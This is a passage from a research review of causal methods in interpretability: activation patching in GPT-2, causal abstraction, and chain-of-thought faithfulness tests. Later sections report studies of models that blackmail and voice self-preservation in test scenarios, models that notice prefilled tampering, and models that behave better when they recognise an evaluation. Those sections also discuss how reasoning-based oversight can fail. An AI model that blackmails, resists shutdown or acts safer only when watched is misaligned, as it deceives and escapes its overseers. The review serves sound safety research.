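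Wang and colleagues used stricter tests for the circuit as a whole. With all other heads removed, the 26 heads kept 87% of the model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, so this test cannot show that a circuit is complete. A complete circuit should also respond as the model does when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit did so when the researchers removed random subsets or whole groups of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit is an incomplete account of how GPT-2 does the task.

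The circuit explanation still predicted an error on new sentences. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should cause mistakes. When sentences included an extra mention of the correct name, "Mary", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the extra mention was of "John". Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

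### Heads that compensate for one another

When Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the name instead. They suspected that these backup heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors redundancy.

*The Hydra Effect* describes such self-repair with a simple causal model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) has an input u, a component x that normally equals u, and an output

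y = x + f(x, u), where f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Setting x to 0 activates the backup f, so the output is still u. The total effect of x is zero, although x produces the entire output in every normal run. If the backup were held at its normal value of 0, the same intervention would reduce the output from u to 0. A total effect of zero can therefore mean either that a component is unused or that it has a backup.

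Compensation also makes the two directions of patching give different results. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that removing a head from a clean run and restoring it in a donor run measure different effects. The difference is an interaction term, which measures how much the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Interaction is also why the direct and indirect effects of reviewing agents did not add up to the total effect.

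One Name Mover shows how large this term can be. Restoring it in donor runs raised the logit difference by 2.58, the most of any head, but removing it from clean runs lowered the difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest drop. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by restoration but between 15th and 128th by removal. Restoration can miss heads that detect a repeated name. They have nothing to detect in a donor prompt without one, so restoring their outputs there has little effect. All nine such heads were among the top 26 by removal, but only one was by restoration.

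The choice of donor prompt also matters. The two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.92 when the donor prompt swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. Swapping the names doesn't solve the problem, because a name is still repeated and some of the heads that detect the repetition stay hidden.

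The heads behave even less like independent parts when they are patched in groups. Patching all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while patching only the circuit's 26 lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads shift the model's output towards the correct name when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong name when the circuit is patched. Adding up effects measured one head at a time would not reveal this.

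A low score when a head is removed also doesn't prove that the head is a spare for the Name Movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads mentioned above had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were present. A different backup head did behave like a spare, and its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Movers were removed.

### Directions that are normally dormant

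Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole head, because a concept may be spread over many activations. They replace the component along that direction with the donor run's and leave everything at right angles to it unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can produce the expected output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

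A network with three hidden activations illustrates the problem. For an input x, the activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The network copies its input to the output through h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ could affect it but is zero on every input. A clean run on 1 has activations (1, 0, 1), and a donor run on 5 has activations (5, 0, 5). Patching the clean run along the direction (1, 1, 0) changes its activations to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. The output would be the same if the direction carried the input, but the patch left h₃ unchanged. The two runs differ along this direction only because of h₁, and the patch changed the output only by making h₂ nonzero.

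Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions should be common in the layers between attention heads, where many activation patterns have no effect on the output and some of these vary with the input. One proposed check is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and patch again. If the effect mostly disappears, the direction was misleading.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They apply the check to h₃, the direction the network actually uses. The unread part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, −0.4, 0.8), and patching along the rest, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of only 1.8. The check would therefore reject the correct direction.

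This counterexample depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues note that the original implementation rescales the remaining direction to length 1. The rescaled direction turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5 again, although they expect rescaling to make the failure worse. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also passes the rescaled check, so in this network rescaling stops the check from rejecting the correct direction but makes it accept a wrong one.

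Wu and colleagues' criticism of the evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. In the layers where Makelov and colleagues reported misleading directions, patching changed the answer to the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues took this as a failure to find anything. But Makelov and colleagues measured how far the patch moved the logit difference, which can change a lot without changing the answer.

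Both sides agree on the patch's effect but disagree about whether it reveals something about how the network works. The effect shows what the network would compute from activations of (3, 2, 1). But h₂ is zero in every normal run, so the effect cannot explain how the network normally copies its input. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that did carry the position of the names, and supported this finding with further experiments on how the model uses that direction. Lin and Liu, who audited causal language in this field, list the absence of dormant pathways among the assumptions that patching needs but papers rarely state.

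### Activations that the model never produces

The pattern (3, 2, 1) is an extreme case of a wider problem. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common methods, including adding the average difference between two groups and patching along learned directions, and all three produced activations outside the model's normal range. This happens partly because patching can combine values that don't normally occur together. For example, if a model's normal activations fill a circle, a patch that takes the horizontal coordinate from a point on the right edge and the vertical coordinate from a point at the top produces a point outside the circle.

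Some of these departures are harmless to claims about the output because nothing downstream responds to them. Others switch on hidden pathways. In one of the paper's examples, a small network recognises class A through either of two units, and a third unit stays at zero for every normal input. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to the activations for one class-B input makes the network answer A, as intended, but only because the third unit switches on. Researchers construct refusal directions in the same way, so a model that refuses after steering may not be refusing through its usual mechanism.

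A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, even though those contexts would not produce C without the patch. Tests limited to the first set of contexts could not reveal the pathway to C.

To reduce this problem, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when they train the patching directions. It pulls each patched activation towards the average of normal activations with the intended combination of values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty made the patched activations closer to normal ones without making the patches less accurate. On artificial data, directions trained with the penalty alone also worked better on classes not used in training. The penalty reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out, since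 even a small departure can activate one. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones, partly because the answer depends on the claim. For example, activity that has no effect on the output still matters when explaining the layers in between.

### Changing two heads at once

Descriptions of circuits usually combine effects that researchers measured one head at a time. Combining them assumes that a head's effect stays the same when another head changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one site at a time generally cannot test this assumption.

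In the example with two heads, B copies A, and both are at 2 in the clean run. Single-site patching reaches only two lines of states, which the paper calls arms. Patching B leaves A at 2, and patching A sets B to the same value as A. Two mechanisms for the logit difference, A + B and A + B + (A − 2)(B − A), agree on both arms because the extra term is zero there.

| State | How to reach it | A + B | A + B + (A − 2)(B − A) |
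|---|---|---|---|
| A = 2, B = 2 | Clean run | 4 | 4 |
| A = 2, B = 0 | Patch B | 2 | 2 |
| A = 0, B = 0 | Patch A, let B recompute | 0 | 0 |
| A = 0, B = 2 | Patch A, hold B | 2 | −2 |

With A at 2, lowering B from 2 to 0 reduces the logit difference by 2 under both mechanisms. With A at 0, the same change reduces it by 2 under the first mechanism and raises it by 2 under the second. Single-site data cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, however much is collected. For any connection of the form B = mA + c, with clean value a₀ for A, the term (A − a₀)(B − mA − c) is likewise zero in single-site data.

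The paper also calculates how much single-site patching leaves undetermined. Suppose the logit difference is a cubic polynomial in A and B, which has ten coefficients. On each arm, it becomes a cubic in one variable, which has four. Because the arms share the clean state, single-site data determine only 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 quantities, leaving three of the ten dimensions (30.0%) unknown. With five sites, there are 56 coefficients and the data determine 16 quantities, leaving 71.4% unknown. Setting all the sites jointly, with at least four values for each, would determine every coefficient.

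These percentages are exact for idealised connections of the form mA + c. On other connections, single-site patching misses less. If B depends on A through a normalisation step, the simplest term that patching can miss is of degree 5. If B depends on A through a softmax, the function that heads use to distribute attention, patching cannot miss any polynomial term.

Kadu and colleagues then made 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each on one pair of attention layers. Single-site patching was at least slightly sensitive to every cubic term in every run. But in 171 runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when both sites changed at once as when only one did. In 180 runs, this advantage was larger than for 95% of randomly chosen terms. The analysis was post hoc, since the researchers chose it after inspecting these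 runs.

Weak evidence about an interaction doesn't mean that the interaction is large. To measure its size, Kadu and colleagues returned to the sentences about Mary and John. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when an S-Inhibition Head's output is set to u and a Name Mover's to v, and let c stand for each head's clean output. They calculated

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, c) − Y(c, v) + Y(c, c)

T is the change in the Name Mover's effect when the S-Inhibition Head changes from c to u. It is zero if the mechanism only adds the two outputs. In the table above, with both patched values at 0, T is 0 for the first mechanism and 4 for the second.

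In the median of 31 runs on three prompts, T had a typical size (root mean square) of 2.62% of the Name Mover's usual effect. Individual combinations of outputs deviated more, by up to 17.4% in the median run. Kadu and colleagues then registered two limits on the size of T and tested them on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. All eight templates met both limits, though these were fairly loose. A planned comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive, because most of those heads' interactions were too small to distinguish clearly from numerical noise. The registered plan required every criterion to be met, so the researchers call the overall result exploratory.

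The test also leaves out the main way these heads interact. S-Inhibition Heads change what the Name Movers attend to, and therefore what they write, but here the researchers set the Name Mover's output by hand. The small T shows that the effects of the two outputs nearly add up when both are fixed, but not that the effects of two ordinary patches do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues let the later heads recompute and found that patching one S-Inhibition Head halved the effects of both Negative Name Movers. The two results are compatible if S-Inhibition mostly changes what later heads write and hardly changes how the outputs combine.

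A formula fitted to single-site data could not replace the joint experiment. A cubic fitted to such data mis-estimated T by 7.45 logits in the median run, while assuming that T was zero gave an error of 0.01 logits.

### Testing a simple causal model against the network

The effects of single heads do not by themselves explain what the network computes. Causal abstraction makes such an explanation precise. A researcher proposes a simple causal model and states which parts of the network correspond to each variable in the causal model. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if matching interventions on both always give matching results.

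The three-neuron network from the first section returns the larger of two numbers a and b. It has a natural abstraction with two variables, the gap |a − b| and the sum a + b, whose output is half their total. In the network, N₁ + N₂ corresponds to the gap and N₃ to the sum. An interchange intervention tests this correspondence by replacing a variable's value in one run with its value from a donor run. If the first run has inputs 5 and 3, its sum is 8, and if the donor run has inputs 3 and 9, its gap is 6. The abstraction therefore predicts an output of ½(6 + 8) = 7 when the donor's gap is used in the first run. Copying N₁ and N₂ from the donor run into the first run of the network gives ½(0 + 6 + 8) = 7, as predicted.

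If the researcher had wrongly matched the gap with N₁ alone, the same test would have given ½(0 + 0 + 8) = 4. But with donor inputs of 9 and 3, the wrong match gives 7, the same as the correct one. A researcher who used only pairs with the larger number first would have found perfect agreement.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network does what the simple model predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) says that perfect alignment requires agreement under all interventions, but researchers usually test a random sample. They also often train an algorithm to find the matching directions in the network. This search needs limits. Grant and colleagues cite a 2025 argument that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible non-linear mapping can align any causal model with a network. With such a mapping, high accuracy would reveal little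 about the network.

Asiaee adds confidence intervals for the accuracy that remain valid however often researchers check their results. Ordinary intervals become invalid when researchers check as they go and stop once the accuracy looks good, which they often do. The researcher also has to state which inputs and interventions the accuracy is averaged over, and this choice can decide the result. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. When each unit was swapped with a probability of 10%, the best version agreed with the original in 99.0% of tests, and 64 tests were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. When the probability was 50%, the same version agreed in 68.9% of tests, and none of the simplified versions reached 90%.

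Asiaee also certified circuits for the sentences about Mary and John, by restoring heads' activations from a clean run in a corrupted one. Restoring three Name Movers recovered 96.4% of the clean logit difference, and restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2%. Both were certified above 90% after about 100 tests. The certificate for the three heads shows that restoring them is sufficient, but not how they come to copy the right name, which the other heads in the circuit are supposed to explain. Asiaee notes that certification makes an estimate reliable but does not establish that the proposed explanation captures the network's causal structure.

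*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) addresses that gap by comparing rival explanations. The procedure starts with a list of candidate causal models that all fit the observations. It repeatedly picks an intervention on which the candidates disagree, carries it out and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. Once the remaining candidates agree on every permitted intervention, they also match the real system on those interventions, provided the true model was on the list.

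They tested this on networks that classified images in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, but only edited images could reveal whether they used shape or colour. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network used. The certificates were valid whenever the true model was on the list of candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate used, certificates about that unit could be invalid without warning. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of the invalid certificates.

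## Editing a model's written reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers hope to oversee models by reading it, because signs of a harmful plan may appear there before the model acts. The reasoning can serve as a warning if it only correlates with the behaviour, as a falling barometer does with a storm. But an overseer who corrects a step, or approves an action because the stated reasons are good, assumes that the answer depends on what the model wrote. A warning based only on correlation can also stop working, because training can change what models write without changing what they do.

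### Why agreement between reasoning and answer is weak evidence

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a model has to predict the output of a function that adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For the input 3, the model writes that the intermediate value is 4 and then answers 8. It may have doubled the 4 it had written, or it may have worked out 8 directly from the code without using the written 4.

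Let X be the question, M the written reasoning and Y the answer. The arrows X → M and X → Y are enough to make the reasoning and answer agree, even without an arrow M → Y, because the question is a confounder that affects both through activations that don't appear in the text. Comparing runs on the same question doesn't help if the model always picks the most likely next token, because each question then produces only one chain of thought.

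Researchers can instead change one step of the reasoning, leave the question alone and see whether the answer changes to match. They do this by prefilling, which means writing or editing part of a model's response and letting the model continue from there. If they change the 4 to a 7, a model that uses its written reasoning should answer 14, and one that works from the code should still answer 8. The test estimates P(Y | X, do(M = m)), the probability of answer Y to question X when the written reasoning M is set to m.

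### Contradicting the first step

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) tested an agent based on GPT-4o by rewriting its first reasoning step to contradict the original, then having the agent generate all later steps and a new answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored how similar the old and new answers were. The answer stayed nearly the same in 92% of cases for general knowledge and 96% for science, but only 20% for mathematics. In one case, the inserted step denied that humans cause climate change, and the agent still reached almost exactly its original answer.

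These figures are rough at best. The paper describes a set of 500 queries but reports its overall rate, 76.7%, for 30 traces. The three separate rates cannot all come from those 30, since a rate of 96% requires at least 23 traces and a rate of 92% at least 12 more. However, *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026), a pilot study, found a similar pattern with a different method. It replaced the activations at the written reasoning with activations from runs without written reasoning. Answers to factual questions often depended only weakly on the reasoning, while answers to some arithmetic and logic problems depended on short stretches of it.

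Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning is largely theatre. But the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. Because the later steps could change in response to the edit, the test measured the total effect of the first step. That effect can be zero when later text corrects the edit, much as backup heads compensate in GPT-2. An answer that follows a written correction may still depend entirely on the written reasoning. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark built on similar edits, therefore counts a response as faithful if the model openly corrects the inserted error, and unfaithful if it silently returns to the right answer.

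### Edits with one correct consequence

Somov and colleagues chose four tasks in which a fixed rule computes the answer from a written record, so that each edit to the record leads to exactly one correct answer. To grade a chemistry answer, for example, the model marks each item on a checklist as true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. In one run, the model marked seven items as true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one of those items to false and prefilled the edited checklist up to the words "Final grade", and the model wrote 6. Because the prefilled text ends just before the answer, the model can't dispute the edit before giving the grade.

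When a model's own record was right, the researchers introduced an error, and when it was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one. Averaged over 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, the answers matched the records as follows:

| Task | Written record | Answer fits own record | Answer fits edited record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Checklist | 63% | 58% | 46% |
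| Checking claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements about tables | Query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Execution trace | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues emphasise that the last column is 7 to 24 percentage points below the first answer column, depending on the task. That difference can never be negative, because fitting both records is harder than fitting one, and ordinary mistakes would also produce it. If a model fitted 63% of records of each kind and its errors were unrelated, it would fit both in only 40% of cases. The column for edited records is better evidence, and shows that the models followed edited checklists nearly as well as their own and edited table queries considerably better than their own.

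The clearest sign of a bypass is in the programming task. Qwen3-235B, the largest model, gave answers that matched its own trace in 74% of cases, but answers that matched the edited trace in only 17%. A capable model can compute the output from the code, and this one apparently did so when the edited trace implied a different output.

Somov and colleagues also let the models pass the record to an external program that computed the answer. The gap between how often answers fit one record and how often they fit both then fell below 3 points in most settings. They conclude that the models had mostly failed because they struggled to apply the rule, not because they ignored the record. But a model can pass this version of the test by copying the record, so passing doesn't show that the model would have used the record when working out the answer itself. The arrangement is still useful for oversight,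 because an overseer can change the grade by correcting the checklist, provided that the model passes the checklist on unaltered.

Other remedies were less reliable. The researchers told Qwen3 8B, in the strongest terms they tried, to trust the record over everything else. This raised the share of grading items where its answers fitted both records from 52% to 63%, but lowered the share for checking claims from 31% to 21%. Training the model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised the grading share to 73%. For checking claims, the same training raised accuracy from 63% to 92%, but the share that fitted both records barely changed, at 29%.

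The paper describes its set-up as a front-door graph, which assumes that the question affects the answer only through the record. The experiment is supposed to test this assumption, but its results don't depend on it.

Models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. Somov and colleagues interpret this as an effect of the edit's direction. But they could correct errors only where the model's record was already wrong, so they tested the two kinds of edit on different items. The items with wrong records were probably harder, which could also explain the gap.

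### What happens when researchers score only correct answers

The same problem arises when researchers run the test only on questions the model got right. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave two small Qwen3 models chains of two to six lookups among facts about made-up words. Changing a written step in the larger model's reasoning switched its answer to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases. Replacing the activations at that step in one layer did so in 76.9%. They take the gap as a sign that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the reasoning. But replacing activations in one layer leaves the original word in the text, so it could equally understate that dependence.

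The analysis included only runs with a correct answer in the right format, which were 224 of 250 for the larger model and 120 of 250 for the smaller one. The smaller model's patching result, 54.8%, covers fewer than half of its runs. If each run counted equally, the rate for all 250 could be anywhere between about 26% and 78%.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, work out how much this kind of filtering changes a score. For each item, let A = 1 if the answer changes as it should after the edit, and C = 1 if the model's original answer was correct. The score over all items is the average of A, written E[A]. The score over correctly answered items is P(A = 1 | C = 1), which equals E[AC] / E[C], because the product AC is 1 only when both are 1. The gap between the two scores is

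Δ = E[AC] / E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A] E[C]) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The last step uses the definition of covariance, Cov(A, C) = E[AC] − E[A] E[C], and that E[C] is the share of correct answers. The formula holds for any set of items and requires no causal assumptions. Filtering is harmless if A and C are uncorrelated, as they always are when the model answers every item correctly.

Item difficulty can confound the relationship between whether a model is right and whether it follows an edit to its reasoning. Suppose researchers test 500 easy items and 500 hard ones. On easy items, the model is right 90% of the time and follows the edit 80% of the time. On hard items, the figures are 30% and 40%. Within each group, being right and following the edit are unrelated.

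| | Items | Correct | Followed the edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 450 | 400 | 360 |
| Hard | 500 | 150 | 200 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 420 |

The model followed the edit on 60% of all items and on 70% of those it answered correctly (420 of 600). The formula gives the same 10-point gap, since the covariance is 0.42 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.06, and 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.10. Filtering leaves the rate at 80% for easy items (360 of 450) and 40% for hard ones (60 of 150). It raises the overall rate because it increases the share of easy items from 50% to 75%.

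Now suppose all items are equally difficult, but the model can reach the answer in two ways. It relies on its written reasoning for half of the items and, independently, has a shortcut, such as a remembered answer, for half. Either one always gives the right answer, and the model is wrong when it has neither. Correctness is therefore a collider, meaning a common effect of the two. The model follows an edit exactly when it relies on its reasoning. Of 1,000 items, it answers 750 correctly, and it relied on its reasoning for 500 of these. Keeping only the correct answers raises the score from 50% to 66.7%.

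The graph for this case is reliance → correct ← shortcut. Across all items, whether the model relied on its reasoning is independent of whether a shortcut was available. Among the items the model answered correctly, it relied on its reasoning in all 250 without a shortcut but only half of the 500 with one.

Even without shortcuts, there is a gap if relying on the written reasoning affects correctness. In this example, only 500 items would then be correct, all through written reasoning, and the filtered score would be 100%. Shortcuts make the gap smaller here, but they can also reverse its sign if they are more dependable than the reasoning. In one of Pan and Pan's simulations, reasoning almost never succeeds without a shortcut. Filtering changes one model's score from 45% to 50% and another's from 70% to 31%, so the model that depends less on its reasoning gets the higher filtered score.

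### The gap in practice

Pan and Pan measured the gap on arithmetic problems with several linked steps, for which a program can compute the right answer before and after any edit. Their largest run gave 1,000 problems to the model GLM-5.3:

| | Responded correctly to the edit | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct | 299 | 216 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 |

GLM-5.3 responded correctly to the edit on 507 of the 1,000 problems (50.7%). Among the 515 problems it had originally solved, it did so on 299 (58.1%), so counting only those problems raised its score by 7.4 points. The gaps for three other models that made some mistakes were 6.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points, and chance could explain the smaller two.

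Pan and Pan grouped the problems by the number of editable operations to see how much of the gap was associated with difficulty. Differences between these groups account for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, or about 3.1 of the 7.4 points, with a 95% interval from 26.8% to 69.1%. In the invented example, such differences account for the whole gap. The 42.8% describes an association, and it depends on how the problems are grouped. Grouping them by how far the edit moved the correct answer gives 26.6%. The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since GLM-5.3 responded correctly to 92% of edits in problems with one operation and 32% in problems with seven, but 55% in problems with eleven.

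There is no direct evidence that shortcuts contributed to the gap. Each problem contained a planted hint at the answer, which the edit left unchanged, and a detector found no use of these hints in the main runs. But the detector could detect the use of a correct hint only if the model mentioned it, and 72% of the hints were correct in the run where the researchers checked this. When the researchers worded the prompt to encourage shortcuts, the detector found them in 5 of 50 GLM-5.3 responses.

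The experiment is also less like the usual test than its title suggests. Pan and Pan changed a step in the problem statement, not in the model's own reasoning, and presented the result as a fresh task, so A records whether the model solved the altered problem. Some of the correlation between A and C may arise because a model that can solve one version can usually solve the other. The formula applies equally well to edits of a model's own reasoning, but the gap could be much larger or smaller.

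Even its direction could differ. In a replication covering 11 models, Dhoot found that models mostly give unfaithful reasoning on easy tasks, which they can do without reasoning. If models answer easy questions correctly and rely less on their reasoning to do so, A and C are negatively correlated, and filtering makes the reasoning look less important than it is.

Pan and Pan also checked which items 18 earlier papers had used for their scores. Two papers from 2025, one about shortcuts in competition mathematics and one about which reasoning steps matter, each restricted one analysis to correct answers but also included analyses without this restriction. Others selected items differently, for example by keeping only those where a hint had changed the answer, or where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Pan and Pan picked the papers by hand, so the review doesn't show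 how common the practice is. They recommend scoring all items when the right response to an edit is known for each one. For most questions in ordinary language it isn't known, and researchers should then say which items the score covers.

### Models that notice the edit

Even if researchers score every item, an inserted step may not look like something the model would have written, and the model may respond to that difference instead of to the step's content.

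Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that sentences inserted into a model's reasoning had much smaller effects than sentences the model generated itself. They studied reasoning models in scenarios where the models often resorted to blackmail, and added sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models or copied from the same model's reasoning in another context had effects close to zero. The researchers also had the model generate many continuations from the same point and kept those that expressed the intended idea. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

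Resampling of this kind is a legitimate experiment, although it looks like only conditioning. Once the preceding text is fixed, only a random draw determines which sentence the model produces, so observing a sentence and inserting it by hand lead to the same prediction. The handwritten sentences must therefore have had weaker effects because they were different sentences. "Adding doubt" covers many possible edits, and researchers who test one wording can't assume that another would have the same effect.

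Macar and colleagues also found that models often bring back a deleted idea later in their reasoning, so they resampled until the idea no longer reappeared. Statements of self-preservation disappeared after a few attempts, and their absence hardly affected the decision to blackmail. Plans were harder to remove, and removing them affected the decision more. An experimenter who deletes a plan only once may wrongly conclude that it was unimportant.

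In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured what they call prefill awareness, a model's ability to notice text inserted into its side of a conversation. They asked eight models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option, either as reasoning, as the start of the answer or as an earlier reply, and asked the model whether someone had tampered with its side of the conversation.

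Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text appeared, and never raised a false alarm. Four of the eight models detected almost nothing. Claude resisted 48.6% of the inserted reasoning, meaning that its final answer did not follow it. In 32% to 40% of trials, depending on the kind of insertion, Claude either detected the text but followed it anyway or resisted it without reporting anything unusual.

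The detection figures could be too low or too high. The models had to answer immediately, which may have lowered detection. Under the most favourable prompting, Claude detected 95% of inserted reasoning. But Claude does not allow users to prefill its hidden reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put the text in a visible block marked as thinking. When Claude detected inserted reasoning and explained why, it mentioned an odd structure, mainly this marker, in 97% of cases. A better disguised edit might have escaped notice. In tests on longer agent transcripts, the testing software had added hidden tags to some messages, and Claude sometimes cited them.

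An edit can therefore change both what the reasoning says and whether it looks like the model's own. If the answer stays the same, it may never have depended on the reasoning, or the model may rely on its own reasoning but have discounted a step that looked foreign. The experiment still gives the correct probability of each answer after that particular edit, but it may not show how much the model depends on unedited reasoning. This is a bigger concern for the most capable models than for the 12 models in *Breaking the Chain*, since the Gemma and Qwen models that Wang and colleagues tested were among those that detected almost nothing.

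Wang and colleagues varied the two changes independently. Some insertions argued for the model's usual preference and others against it, and the researchers had other models rephrase both kinds. Rephrasing made the Claude models much more likely to detect an insertion but had little effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference. Much of the resistance may therefore come from the question's direct influence on the answer, which these edits are meant to reveal, rather than from a reaction to tampering. But the questions were about tastes, and the result may not hold for reasoning that a model needs to solve a problem. Tests that prefill a statement about whether the model is being evaluated need the same kind of control.

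## Whether knowing it is being tested makes a model behave better

Developers test models before release and use the results to predict how the models will behave in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used, could make these predictions unreliable. A model that refuses harmful requests more often when it notices a test will look safer than it is. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one of Anthropic's models because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

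Four variables are enough to lay out the problem: the prompt, internal awareness (whatever in the activations represents that this is a test), written awareness (a remark such as "the user might be testing me" in the chain of thought) and refusal. They form this graph:

- prompt → internal awareness, because some prompts look like tests
- prompt → refusal, because models also refuse harmful requests from real users
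- internal awareness → written awareness
- written awareness → refusal
- internal awareness → refusal

Researchers disagree about the last two arrows. Knowing about a test makes a model refuse more if setting internal awareness would increase refusal by either route. Nobody can set internal awareness directly. Researchers can edit the written remark, which tests only the arrow from written awareness to refusal, or change activations that they believe carry the awareness.

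### Refusal with and without a remark about testing

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) collected 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 52 harmful requests from FORTRESS, a benchmark of jailbreak-style prompts. The model refused in 63.3% of the responses that mentioned a possible test and in 36.3% of the others.

Part of this gap comes from the prompts, since some of them lead to both more suspicion and more refusals. If every prompt counts equally in both groups, the rates are 60.9% and 40.1%, and the gap shrinks to about 21 points. This is back-door adjustment for the prompt, the same calculation that corrected the figures for reviewed agent runs. This adjustment can't remove all the confounding, because the model samples its words at random and so reasons differently each time, even on the same prompt. When its reasoning dwells on the dangers of a request,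 it may be more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse.

The refusal rate also varied with the kind of test the model suspected. On a slightly larger set of 55 prompts, the model refused in 79.8% of responses that described a test of its safety, such as whether it would respect its limits, in 42.6% of those that described a test of its abilities, and in 34.7% of those that mentioned no test. A model that writes about a test of its limits has probably already started to think about refusing, so these figures alone don't show that the suspicion causes the refusal.

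### What probes for awareness detect

Heidari and colleagues looked for internal awareness of being tested in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed a direction by averaging the differences in activations between 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They then used this direction to distinguish prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real chatbot conversations. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. It was above 0.7 at each model's best layer but below 0.5 at several other layers, especially in the Olmo models.

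The models rarely showed awareness of being tested in their written responses. GPT-5.4 rated 3,000 responses from each model on a scale from 0 (no awareness) to 3, and at least 93.9% of every model's responses scored 0. The correlation between the internal score and GPT-5.4's rating stayed below 0.19 across all models and layers. In four of the six models, the best correlation was no higher than with random directions.

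Internal awareness may still influence what models write. The AUROC compares tests with real conversations, but the correlation covers only MASK prompts, all of which are tests. If a model internally represents nearly all of them as tests, its internal awareness hardly varies, and even a strong causal link would produce little correlation. Adding the direction to the activations raised written awareness by up to about 0.2 points on the scale in Olmo3-32B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. The intervention therefore supports a causal arrow from internal to written awareness that the correlation didn't reveal. But the strongest additions were as large as the activations, and some settings made Qwen3-32B produce empty responses. A direction built from prompts about evaluators might also make a model write about evaluators without changing its internal awareness of being tested.

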